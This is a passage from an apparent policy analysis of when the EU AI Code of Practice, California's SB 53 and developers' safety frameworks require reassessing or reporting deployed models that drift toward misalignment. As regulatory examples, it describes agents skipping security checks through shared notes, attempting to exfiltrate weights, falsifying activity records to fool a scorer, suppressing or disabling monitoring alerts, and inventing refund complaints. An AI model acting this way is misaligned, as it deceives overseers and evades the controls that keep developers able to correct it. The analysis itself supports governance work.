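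| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially | Yes, through changed propensities |
| The model's use or its integration into AI systems has changed or will change materially | Yes, for example when agents gain a shared memory |
| Serious incidents or near misses have occurred, involving the model or a similar one | Yes, if the change produces a near miss |
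| New developments undermine the tests, materially improve testing methods or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | Yes, even if the behaviour was there all along |

The example about propensities is the most direct. It covers slow changes as well as sudden ones. It also covers changes that have not happened yet, so a developer that sees a clear upward trend should not wait for it to finish before reassessing.

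If the model was misaligned from the start and the tests missed it, the last example applies, because the assessment was wrong even though the model's propensities have not changed. Research on other models could also make that example apply. Given Wu and colleagues' findings on inherited work, a developer that had tested its model only on tasks started from scratch would have reason to ask whether its results apply to real use.

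An agent's blocked attempt to copy out its weights triggers no incident report, but as a near miss it is one of the listed grounds for updating the Model Report. Events involving a similar model can also count, even if that model belongs to another company or has never been released. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore give OpenAI's competitors reason to reassess their own models, if those models have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

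Measure 7.6 is more sensibly read as saying that a developer must examine every near miss it learns of, and update the report if the event casts real doubt on the justification. The literal wording suggests that even a minor near miss requires an update, since the measure lists near misses as grounds without qualification. The drafters could have added a limit, as they did in the rule on reassessing a framework, which counts only near misses that are likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. However, the list illustrates a general test, and the Code's preamble asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

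### A new assessment and its consequences

Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever the conditions for an update arise. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

The new tests must match the expected context of use, including equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model as an agent). For a model whose agents share notes, this is a good reason to test it with a memory other agents have already filled. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

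Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and carry out another round of assessment. It must do the same if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. For example, if a dangerous tendency has grown tenfold in two months and another tenfold rise would exceed the developer's own limit, the developer must act before the limit is reached.

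"Use" includes the developer's own use, so withdrawing a model from customers while it continues to write the company's code may not be enough.

A developer could instead loosen its standard of what is acceptable. Some frameworks have marginal-risk clauses, which address changes to a company's safety approach in response to competitors deploying capable but possibly unsafe models. According to CADE, the AI Office stressed at the July meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

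### How long an update may take

The time limit depends on whether the developer intended the change. A developer that deliberately changes a model, for instance by training it further, must finish the assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market. If the change was not deliberate, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update.

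The Code doesn't define a reasonable time for the update, but it does say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations of systemic risk. With the remaining analysis and internal approval, a careful update could easily take two or three months. A developer that took a year to finish the update after evidence of a dangerous tendency emerged would struggle to defend that as reasonable.

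Measure 7.7 gives the developer five business days to send the update to the AI Office after it is "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures. To facilitate a release, the developer can delay by up to 15 business days if it immediately sends an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

So a short, fixed period follows an open-ended one. The measures on updates do not require the developer to tell the Office that it has found grounds for an update or begun a new assessment. They also do not expressly require it to suspend the model in the meantime, although Measure 1.2 requires safeguards that take account of monitoring results. A serious cyberattack has a five-day reporting deadline, but the Office may learn of a dangerous change in a model's tendencies only after the developer has studied the problem and decided how to respond.

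### The six-monthly update

Measure 7.6 also contains a periodic duty, which does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. If a model is among the developer's most capable models on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. This is potentially the best protection against slow change, because it forces a second look. But the developer can skip the update in any of three situations:

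- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

The exemption for an unchanged model is strictly worded, although it looks circular because a periodic assessment is partly meant to find out whether the model has changed. It applies only if the model's propensities "have not changed", whereas the ordinary duty to update depends on a *material* change. The condition is also not worded as "no known change", although the Code uses similar language elsewhere, so a developer that has never remeasured a model's behaviour cannot show that it qualifies. In practice, the developer may claim the exemption anyway, and the AI Office would have to ask for its evidence.

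A developer can also skip a model's six-month update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month after the update is due. Suppose it releases model A on 1 January, so an update is due by 1 July. If it plans to release the more capable model B on 25 July, it can skip that update. Model B's update is then due by the following 25 January, but the developer can skip it too if it plans to release an even more capable model C on 20 February. It could repeat this indefinitely and never produce a periodic update. If it releases new models more often than every six months, it may not need the exemption, because an older model may no longer be among its "most capable" when its update is due. The Code does not specify how many models count as "most capable".

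This exemption is defensible because the new model needs its own full assessment, and testing teams may do more good by concentrating on it than by re-examining a model that customers are about to leave. The duty to update when the justification fails also still applies to the old model. That answers most of the objection if customers switch quickly. But old models can stay in wide use for a long time, and assessing a new model does not show how its predecessor's behaviour has changed.

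A newly released model could also inherit the problem by taking over a memory full of its predecessor's bad advice, much as later OpenAI agents took over their predecessors' message-signing scheme in July 2026. If the developer tests the new model with an empty memory, it will have tested neither model with that advice present. The exemption also depends on a planned release, and the Code sets no new date for the skipped update if that release is delayed.

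The narrower "similarly safe or safer" exemption requires the developer to compare the model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick capability tests, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk. A company's most capable model will rarely qualify, though a slightly weaker variant might. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or fully assess each model that relied on it.

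### Has a model changed if its weights are the same?

Suppose a company's coding agents share a memory. Over three months they leave each other more and more notes recommending a shortcut that skips a security check, and they take the shortcut more and more often. Have the model's propensities changed, even though nobody has retrained it?

The company could say no, because the weights are the same and the Code's preamble says that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems. But this argument conflicts with the Code's examples of change, which include access to additional tools and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works), neither of which alters the weights. The glossary also treats the same model with different tools as different versions. The preamble also says that assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which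 a model may be integrated.

The developer may still need to update its assessment even if it makes the better argument that the model always tended to follow its colleagues' notes and only the notes have changed. That is a reasonable account of what a propensity is, but if the assessment assumed that the model would rarely skip the check, it is now inaccurate. Inaccuracy is a ground for an update whatever caused it. If agents received the shared memory only after release, the model's integration has also changed.

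The argument is stronger against the six-monthly update. The exemption from that update refers to the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, but not to its use, its integration or the accuracy of the assessment. A developer that defines propensities narrowly could therefore claim that all three are unchanged even if its agents behave worse every month. It would still have to explain why interactions with other AI models don't count as a change in affordances, since an appendix to the Code lists them under "affordances and other systemic risk sources".

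The broader reading seems right. The Code describes propensities as tendencies "to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which also supports this reading. If an agent harms someone, the harm is no smaller because the same weights would have behaved well with an empty memory. The text is still open to dispute, but the AI Office could resolve most of the dispute with a sentence confirming that behaviour in the actual deployment counts.

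A further, less certain argument rests on the system prompt, which the Model Report must include. The glossary defines a system prompt to include "contextual information provided to a model before a user interaction begins", and notes that software loads into every session arguably fit that definition. But the developer must provide the prompt as part of explaining how it *intends* the model to operate, and nobody intended the agents' notes about skipping checks.

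### Who decides what is material?

The Code does not define "material", and the developer initially decides what qualifies. The developer also writes the justification, lists the conditions under which it would fail, sets the criteria for acceptable risk and chooses how to monitor the model. A developer that sets a vague standard at the start will find it easier to conclude later that nothing has undermined its justification.

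Martino Lena (2026) broadens this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, including what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. In her view, nobody compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office, and that outsiders have a limited view of how developers respond to new findings after deployment.

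Martino Lena's claim about disclosure is somewhat too strong for signatories of the Code. They must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to record key decisions so that they can show these records to the AI Office on request. But her criticism applies well to a decision *not* to update, which produces no new Model Report, so the Office will not see the reasoning unless it already suspects something and asks.

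The standard is partly objective, so a developer must act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been undermined, even if it declines to form that belief. It must also compare current figures with the justification in the Model Report, not just with last month's. If a tendency becomes a quarter more common each month, each change may look minor, but after a year the tendency is almost fifteen times as common as the report assumed.

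Companies can also separate the people who judge the risk from those who profit from the model. Commitment 8 divides responsibility into overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Under the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, the executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research or product development. The European Commission published a report on this commitment in October 2026 that includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. Separating the roles should help when the product team would rather call a change immaterial, although everyone still works for the same company.

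In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the chapter, the experts who led the drafting call on the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on compliance as the technology develops. That guidance could usefully include numerical examples of a material change in propensity.

### Reassessing the framework

A changed model may also show that the developer's methods are inadequate. Measure 1.3 therefore requires the developer to carry out a separate assessment of its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. One example in the Code is a model that "has developed or is likely to develop" materially changed propensities, which fits changes that appear after release.

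Even without such grounds, the developer must assess the framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market. This annual review has no exemption for unchanged models or upcoming releases, so a developer cannot avoid it by releasing models quickly. The developer must check whether its methods suit how people use its models now and are likely to use them over the next 12 months. For example, if its agents have begun to share memories but its tests still use isolated agents, the developer should notice the mismatch during this review.

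The review is less useful for learning about a particular model, because it examines procedures and does not necessarily involve testing the model again. The developer must send the AI Office its framework and any update within five business days of confirmation, but Measure 1.4 does not require it to send the assessment itself. If the developer concludes that its framework is adequate, it may send nothing. Existing frameworks have not always been clear about reassessment after deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind promised annual updates to its risk domains but did not explain how new risks found after deployment would lead to new risk modelling.

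### What the public learns

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report without redactions, but the public may receive much less. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks, Model Reports and updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not specifically require it to include the conditions under which the justification would fail, or the changelog explaining why the developer updated the report. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

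Developers have a poor record of volunteering this kind of information. Disclosure after deployment was one of the weakest areas across companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, according to *Silent Updates* (2026).

The necessity condition can also favour publication. If a misaligned habit is spreading through notes in customers' own systems, the developer may be unable to remove it alone. Customers would have to know about the habit to find and delete the notes, so a summary that left it out would be hard to reconcile with Measure 10.2.

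## What must a developer report or reassess under California's SB 53?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. It also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. It has no equivalent of the EU Code's duty to reassess a released model when the argument for its safety no longer holds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

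### Who must comply

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the number at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027.

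A *large* frontier developer had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but most of the other duties and all of the fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very large training run and little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to.

In SB 53, "deploy" means only making a model available to third parties, which is close to what earlier sections called external release. But the reporting duty doesn't depend on release. It covers incidents "pertaining to" any of the developer's frontier models, and the developer must state whether the incident involved internal use. California therefore mostly avoids the EU dispute over models that are not on the market.

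### The four incidents

| Incident | Wording in SB 53 | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or tampering with them | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm on a catastrophic scale, on the most natural reading |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury |
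| Deception of the developer | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Incidents involving weights or loss of control are reportable if they injure even one person, but usually not if nobody is hurt. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model copying its own weights to an outside server as a serious incident. In California, the same event is reportable only if it injures someone or also meets the test for deception. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the legislature added the injury condition to both definitions by amendment, so this result was deliberate.

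CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law sets "a high bar" and requires reports only for deaths, injuries or the materialization of a catastrophic risk. This accurately describes three of the four types of reportable incident but omits deception, the type most relevant to misalignment.

### Catastrophic risk and the single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident", in which the model does at least one of these things:

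- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as a loss of property. In the EU definition of a serious incident, "property" appears to mean physical objects.

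A catastrophic risk presumably "materializes" only when harm on this scale occurs, since it would be strange to say that the risk of a billion-dollar loss had materialized when the loss was $10 million. But the reporting clause uses the word "harm" without repeating the figures, so one could argue that a $10 million loss also qualifies if the attack behind it could foreseeably have cost a billion.

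The single-incident condition excludes most cumulative harm. Suppose AI purchasing agents start inventing complaints to get refunds, and nobody checks their work. Over a year, they take $500 from suppliers in each of four million transactions, for a total of $2 billion. This may well be theft by false pretense, which SB 53 expressly includes, and the total is twice the threshold, but each theft is only $500. The statute doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that the thefts were one incident because they had a common cause. That argument is weak, because if a common cause were enough, the word "single" would exclude very little.

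Milder habits usually fall outside the definition for another reason. A coding agent that skips a security check is not attacking anyone or committing a crime. If the user had told it to run the check, skipping it might count as evading the user's control, but a developer could reasonably call it carelessness.

The same definition determines which risks a developer must address in its safety framework, its published assessments and its reports on internal use. A developer that foresees large harm building up through millions of small events doesn't have to address that harm in any of these documents.

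However, the danger can build up slowly, as long as the harm itself would come from a single incident. If agents spend months learning from each other's notes how to hide their actions from monitoring, and this makes one devastating cyberattack foreseeable, the risk counts as catastrophic under the statute.

### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is reportable without any injury or damage, but SB 53 attaches several conditions to it.

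Deception qualifies only if the model deceives its developer. The email assistant that softens messages deceives users and recipients, so it doesn't qualify. An agent that hides mistakes from a customer's monitoring software doesn't qualify either, unless it also deceives the model's developer. When a developer uses its own model internally, the developer is also the user, so an agent that lies to its user is also deceiving its developer.

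The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. If an agent falsely claims to have tested some code, meeting this condition may depend on whether the test was a safety check or just part of the job.

SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and a model can subvert monitoring without deceiving anyone. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California cites this finding in its suit against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert looks deceptive because it leads the developer to believe that nothing happened, but disabling a monitor may not be if it leaves an obvious gap in the records. The law's definition of an incident also requires that a model *uses*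 deceptive techniques, so a developer that learns only that its model could use them has no incident to report.

It is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. "To subvert" could describe the model's purpose or the result. The California Legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and wrote in its findings that timely reporting should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Both passages favour counting failed attempts. A rule limited to successful deception would also leave out the attempts that developers are most likely to notice.

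Deception isn't a reportable incident if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers build tests that tempt models to deceive them, and if every positive result could require a report, they would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion also leaves out some of the best evidence that a model has become more prone to deception. If a developer repeats a deception test on a released model and finds that the rate has risen from 1% to 30%, the increase is alarming but not reportable. The developer would have a reportable incident only if it saw the behaviour outside such a test, though the test result could then help to show how serious that incident is.

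The exclusion doesn't cover every test. Deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of programming or hacking can still be reportable.

Finally, the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. The developer's most recent assessment is the obvious candidate, but whether an increase is material could still be disputed. Suppose the developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000, and the deception shows that one in 10,000 is more realistic. The risk is ten times the earlier estimate, but the developer could say it is still too small to be material.

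As under the EU Code, much depends on what the developer argued before. Deception that defeats monitoring shows more added risk if the developer had relied on monitoring than if it had argued that the model was incapable of serious harm. The word "demonstrates" seems to require more than suspicion, so one ambiguous transcript may not be enough.

The definition could cover gradual change because, read literally, the incident is "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", which describes how a model behaves and doesn't require a particular event. A developer could therefore treat many small deceptions as one incident if together they showed a materially increased risk. But its report must give a date, and there may be no obvious day on which the pattern became serious enough.

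These conditions make it hard to say whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and nothing public suggests damage above $1 billion, so any duty to report would have to rest on the agents' deception. Some agents falsified their activity records in a test of hacking rather than of deception, but apparently they did so to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and isn't monitoring. A critic could reply that a company running tens of thousands of agents supervises them mainly through software. It is even less clear that the falsification, apart from the hacking, demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

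The duty to report was arguable at best. State officials seem to have doubts too, since Newsom's September 2026 order seeks proposals to extend the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026).

### Deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For example, if an agent deceives its developer's monitoring in April and an engineer discovers this on 1 June, the report is due by 16 June.

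But the engineer may discover the deception long before anyone decides that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it reached that conclusion, perhaps after months of analysis. The EU Code limits such delay by starting the reporting period when a developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". SB 53 has no such wording. A court might still be unsympathetic to a company that was slow to reach that conclusion in an obvious case.

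The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the developer learns more later, it "may" file an amended report. SB 53 does not require the regular updates or eventual root cause analysis that the EU Code does, so a developer can report that its model deceived it without ever explaining why.

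OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from members of the public, who can use the same channel. It can pass reports to other parts of the state government or to federal authorities. SB 53 doesn't give OES the power to order a new risk assessment or restrict a model. OES may allow developers to comply through an equivalent federal rule, but no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents when Random Lengths News covered the order.

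### Is there a duty to reassess?

SB 53 does not require a developer to revise a published risk assessment when new evidence appears. Its closest requirements are recurring duties, most of which a developer can meet without re-examining a released model.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty arises only at a release, so a developer owes no new transparency report if a deployed model's behaviour deteriorates because its agents keep reading each other's bad advice.

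A developer might have to make new disclosures under SB 53 if it gives a released model a shared memory. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures. A careful company could count major changes to memory or tools as substantial, while another could count only retraining, and it would be hard to show that this violates the statute.

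Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. A developer can complete this annual review, like the one under the EU Code, by examining its procedures without running any new tests.

The most promising duty requires a large developer to send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to OES in writing. The duty covers unreleased models, and the framework must address the possibility that such models will circumvent oversight.

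The developer may not have to carry out a new assessment for each summary. "Any assessment" suggests that it must summarize whatever assessments it has made, and in some quarters there may be none. The clause ends with "written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the risk information or only to the schedule. The broader reading is more useful, because OES would learn little from summaries that never reflected new evidence, but the grammar allows either. The clause doesn't mention risks from use by customers.

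Ganz and Koch criticize this gap in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion piece for the publication Transformer. They argue that developers do not have to update an assessment when they discover a novel risk, or act on a likely danger until harm has occurred. The text of the law supports the first claim for released models. The second claim is too broad, because a developer must report deception that meets the statutory test even if it has harmed nobody.

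They also hope that OES will use its powers to specify what developers' assessments must contain. The statute offers little clear basis for this. It requires OES to set up a way to submit summaries, but under these provisions it expressly authorizes OES to adopt regulations only about equivalent federal rules. OES could ask for more detail, but a developer might be able to refuse.

A developer can, however, create a reassessment duty for itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its published framework, and failure to do so is punishable. If the developer promises in its framework to conduct a new assessment whenever monitoring reveals a materially worse propensity, that promise becomes enforceable under California law. Without such a promise, SB 53 doesn't require the reassessment. The developer can later weaken the promise if it publishes the change and a justification.

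### False statements and penalties

An outdated assessment could also lead a developer to violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what frontier developers say about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds does not violate the ban.

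Suppose a developer publishes a report in March saying its monitoring reliably catches deception, then learns in June that it doesn't. The March statement was reasonable at the time, so leaving the report online is probably lawful, but repeating the claim in September would be much riskier. If keeping the report online counted as making the statement again each day, as one could argue, the ban on false statements would become a general duty to update, which the legislature could easily have written if it wanted one. The ban gives a developer a reason to stop repeating an old assurance, but the developer can usually do that without announcing what it has found.

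A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks this ban, fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, or violates its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the AI Act. Penalties for several violations could total more, but the statute has no rule for counting violations when, for instance, a report is months late.

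### What the state and the public learn

The public normally won't see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them, the internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

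From 2027, OES must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January. Few companies have frontier models, so OES may have to omit a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. The report also won't necessarily include events that fall short of the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could show no incidents in a year when several models became noticeably less trustworthy.

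From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", the terms that determine what developers must report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

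### Reports from employees

SB 53 lets some employees report dangers that the developer itself may have no duty to report. These "covered employees" are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

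That danger need not have caused an incident. A safety researcher who sees a model getting better at evading control, month after month, could report this to the Attorney General even if the developer has found nothing that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The researcher would still have to connect the trend to a possible catastrophe, so the purchasing agents' $500 thefts would be a poor basis for a report.

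Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must update the employee who made a disclosure every month on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

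Employees outside the covered group have fewer rights, but existing California law protects them when they report legal violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new law makes this protection more useful, because a company that ignores its duties under SB 53 is now breaking the law. An employee who knows that the company has broken a promise in its framework can therefore report it as a violation.

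Ganz and Koch object that this puts the heaviest burden on individuals, who may risk their jobs to reveal what companies should disclose themselves. They add that the legislature removed protections for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement can prevent an evaluator from reporting concerns. This seriously weakens the law's coverage of misalignment found after release, because an outside evaluator may be the first to notice it. They also cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier lab doubted that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to generalize from the result.

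### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 probably define the reportable event much as SB 53 does, though the details may differ. The RAISE Act's definitions were markedly different until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought them into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) still calls the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful", so a developer should check an event against both. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, also uses the term "critical safety incident", and Mondaq describes SB 53 as its model. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than SB 53's, at 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers. Depending on what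 the auditors examine, they could notice a gradual change in a model's behaviour that never produces a reportable incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three states, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

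## What do developers' own safety frameworks require after release?

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no law required one. Voluntary frameworks later served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California and the Code now require developers to have a framework.

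A company's promises in its framework matter most where the law is weak. SB 53 does not require developers to reassess a released model when new evidence appears, and the Code's six-monthly update requirement has wide exemptions. A developer could fill both gaps by adding a few sentences to its framework.

The table below compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies the European Commission was questioning about safety incidents in November 2026. It covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as it stood in May 2026.

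| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is misalignment a tracked risk? | Yes, once a model has enough access and autonomy to sabotage high-stakes work | Yes, as a source of loss of control, with tiers that describe abilities |
| What triggers a new assessment? | A report every 3–6 months, and extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has failed, and a check every six months |
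| Does evidence from deployment count? | It belongs in the regular reports, but is not by itself a trigger for an extra analysis | Yes, for example a serious incident or a riskier use of the model |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The framework names nobody for reassessments; a Safety Advisory Group advises, and an Irish board oversees risk for EU purposes |
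| Who learns of the result? | The board, a separate trust, staff, and the public in redacted form | Authorities where the law requires it, and the public at a model's launch |

### Anthropic's regular reports

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Agents that teach each other to skip security checks in Anthropic's own code might be near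 the threshold, but an assistant that softens emails is far from it.

Under the previous version of the policy, misalignment had no threshold of its own, and Anthropic had to make a case about it only if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

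Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. For each model, the report must present evaluations of capabilities and alignment, other relevant evidence, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Unlike the Code, the policy has no exemption for models that haven't changed or will soon be replaced by better ones.

Anthropic's framework is less strict about what goes into the report. Anthropic doesn't have to run new tests each time, and it can analyse similar models as a group. It must look back at changes in its safeguards, models it put to internal use between reports, and goals it missed. But the list doesn't include a comparison of each model's current behaviour with the last report's findings. Readers will learn whether a bad tendency has, say, doubled in six months only if Anthropic chooses to measure and publish that.

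Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between regular reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. This requirement applies at release, so it doesn't cover later changes.

The other situation arises when Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment risks that "significantly exceed those of all models" it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish. Suppose its last report covered model A, and engineers then find that A has become much more deceptive in internal use. Because A is one of the models already analysed, a literal reading of the clause would compare A with itself. The sensible reading is to compare A's current risk with the risk Anthropic last described, since otherwise the public would keep relying on an outdated analysis.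 But the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, makes the judgment calls on what it means.

If the change appears only in customers' use of a released model, neither rule requires Anthropic to do extra analysis. The problem could then stay out of Anthropic's Risk Reports for nearly seven months, because a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. For example, if Anthropic discovered the problem on 3 August and published a report on 1 September, it could leave the problem out, and the next report would not be due until 1 March. Anthropic could publish sooner, and any legal deadlines would still apply.

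### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets its legal obligations. The Frontier Governance Framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal models if the risk is that they circumvent oversight.

OpenAI lists loss of control as one of four risk categories and names misalignment as a possible cause. It divides the risk into three tiers by what a model can do. A Tier 2 model, for example, can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. If such a model began to evade monitoring in one task out of 1,000 instead of one out of 100,000, it would remain in Tier 2 because its ability would be the same. OpenAI considers the probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is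 acceptable, so a new assessment could take the increase into account, but the tiers provide no reason to begin one. OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory and expects that they may change substantially.

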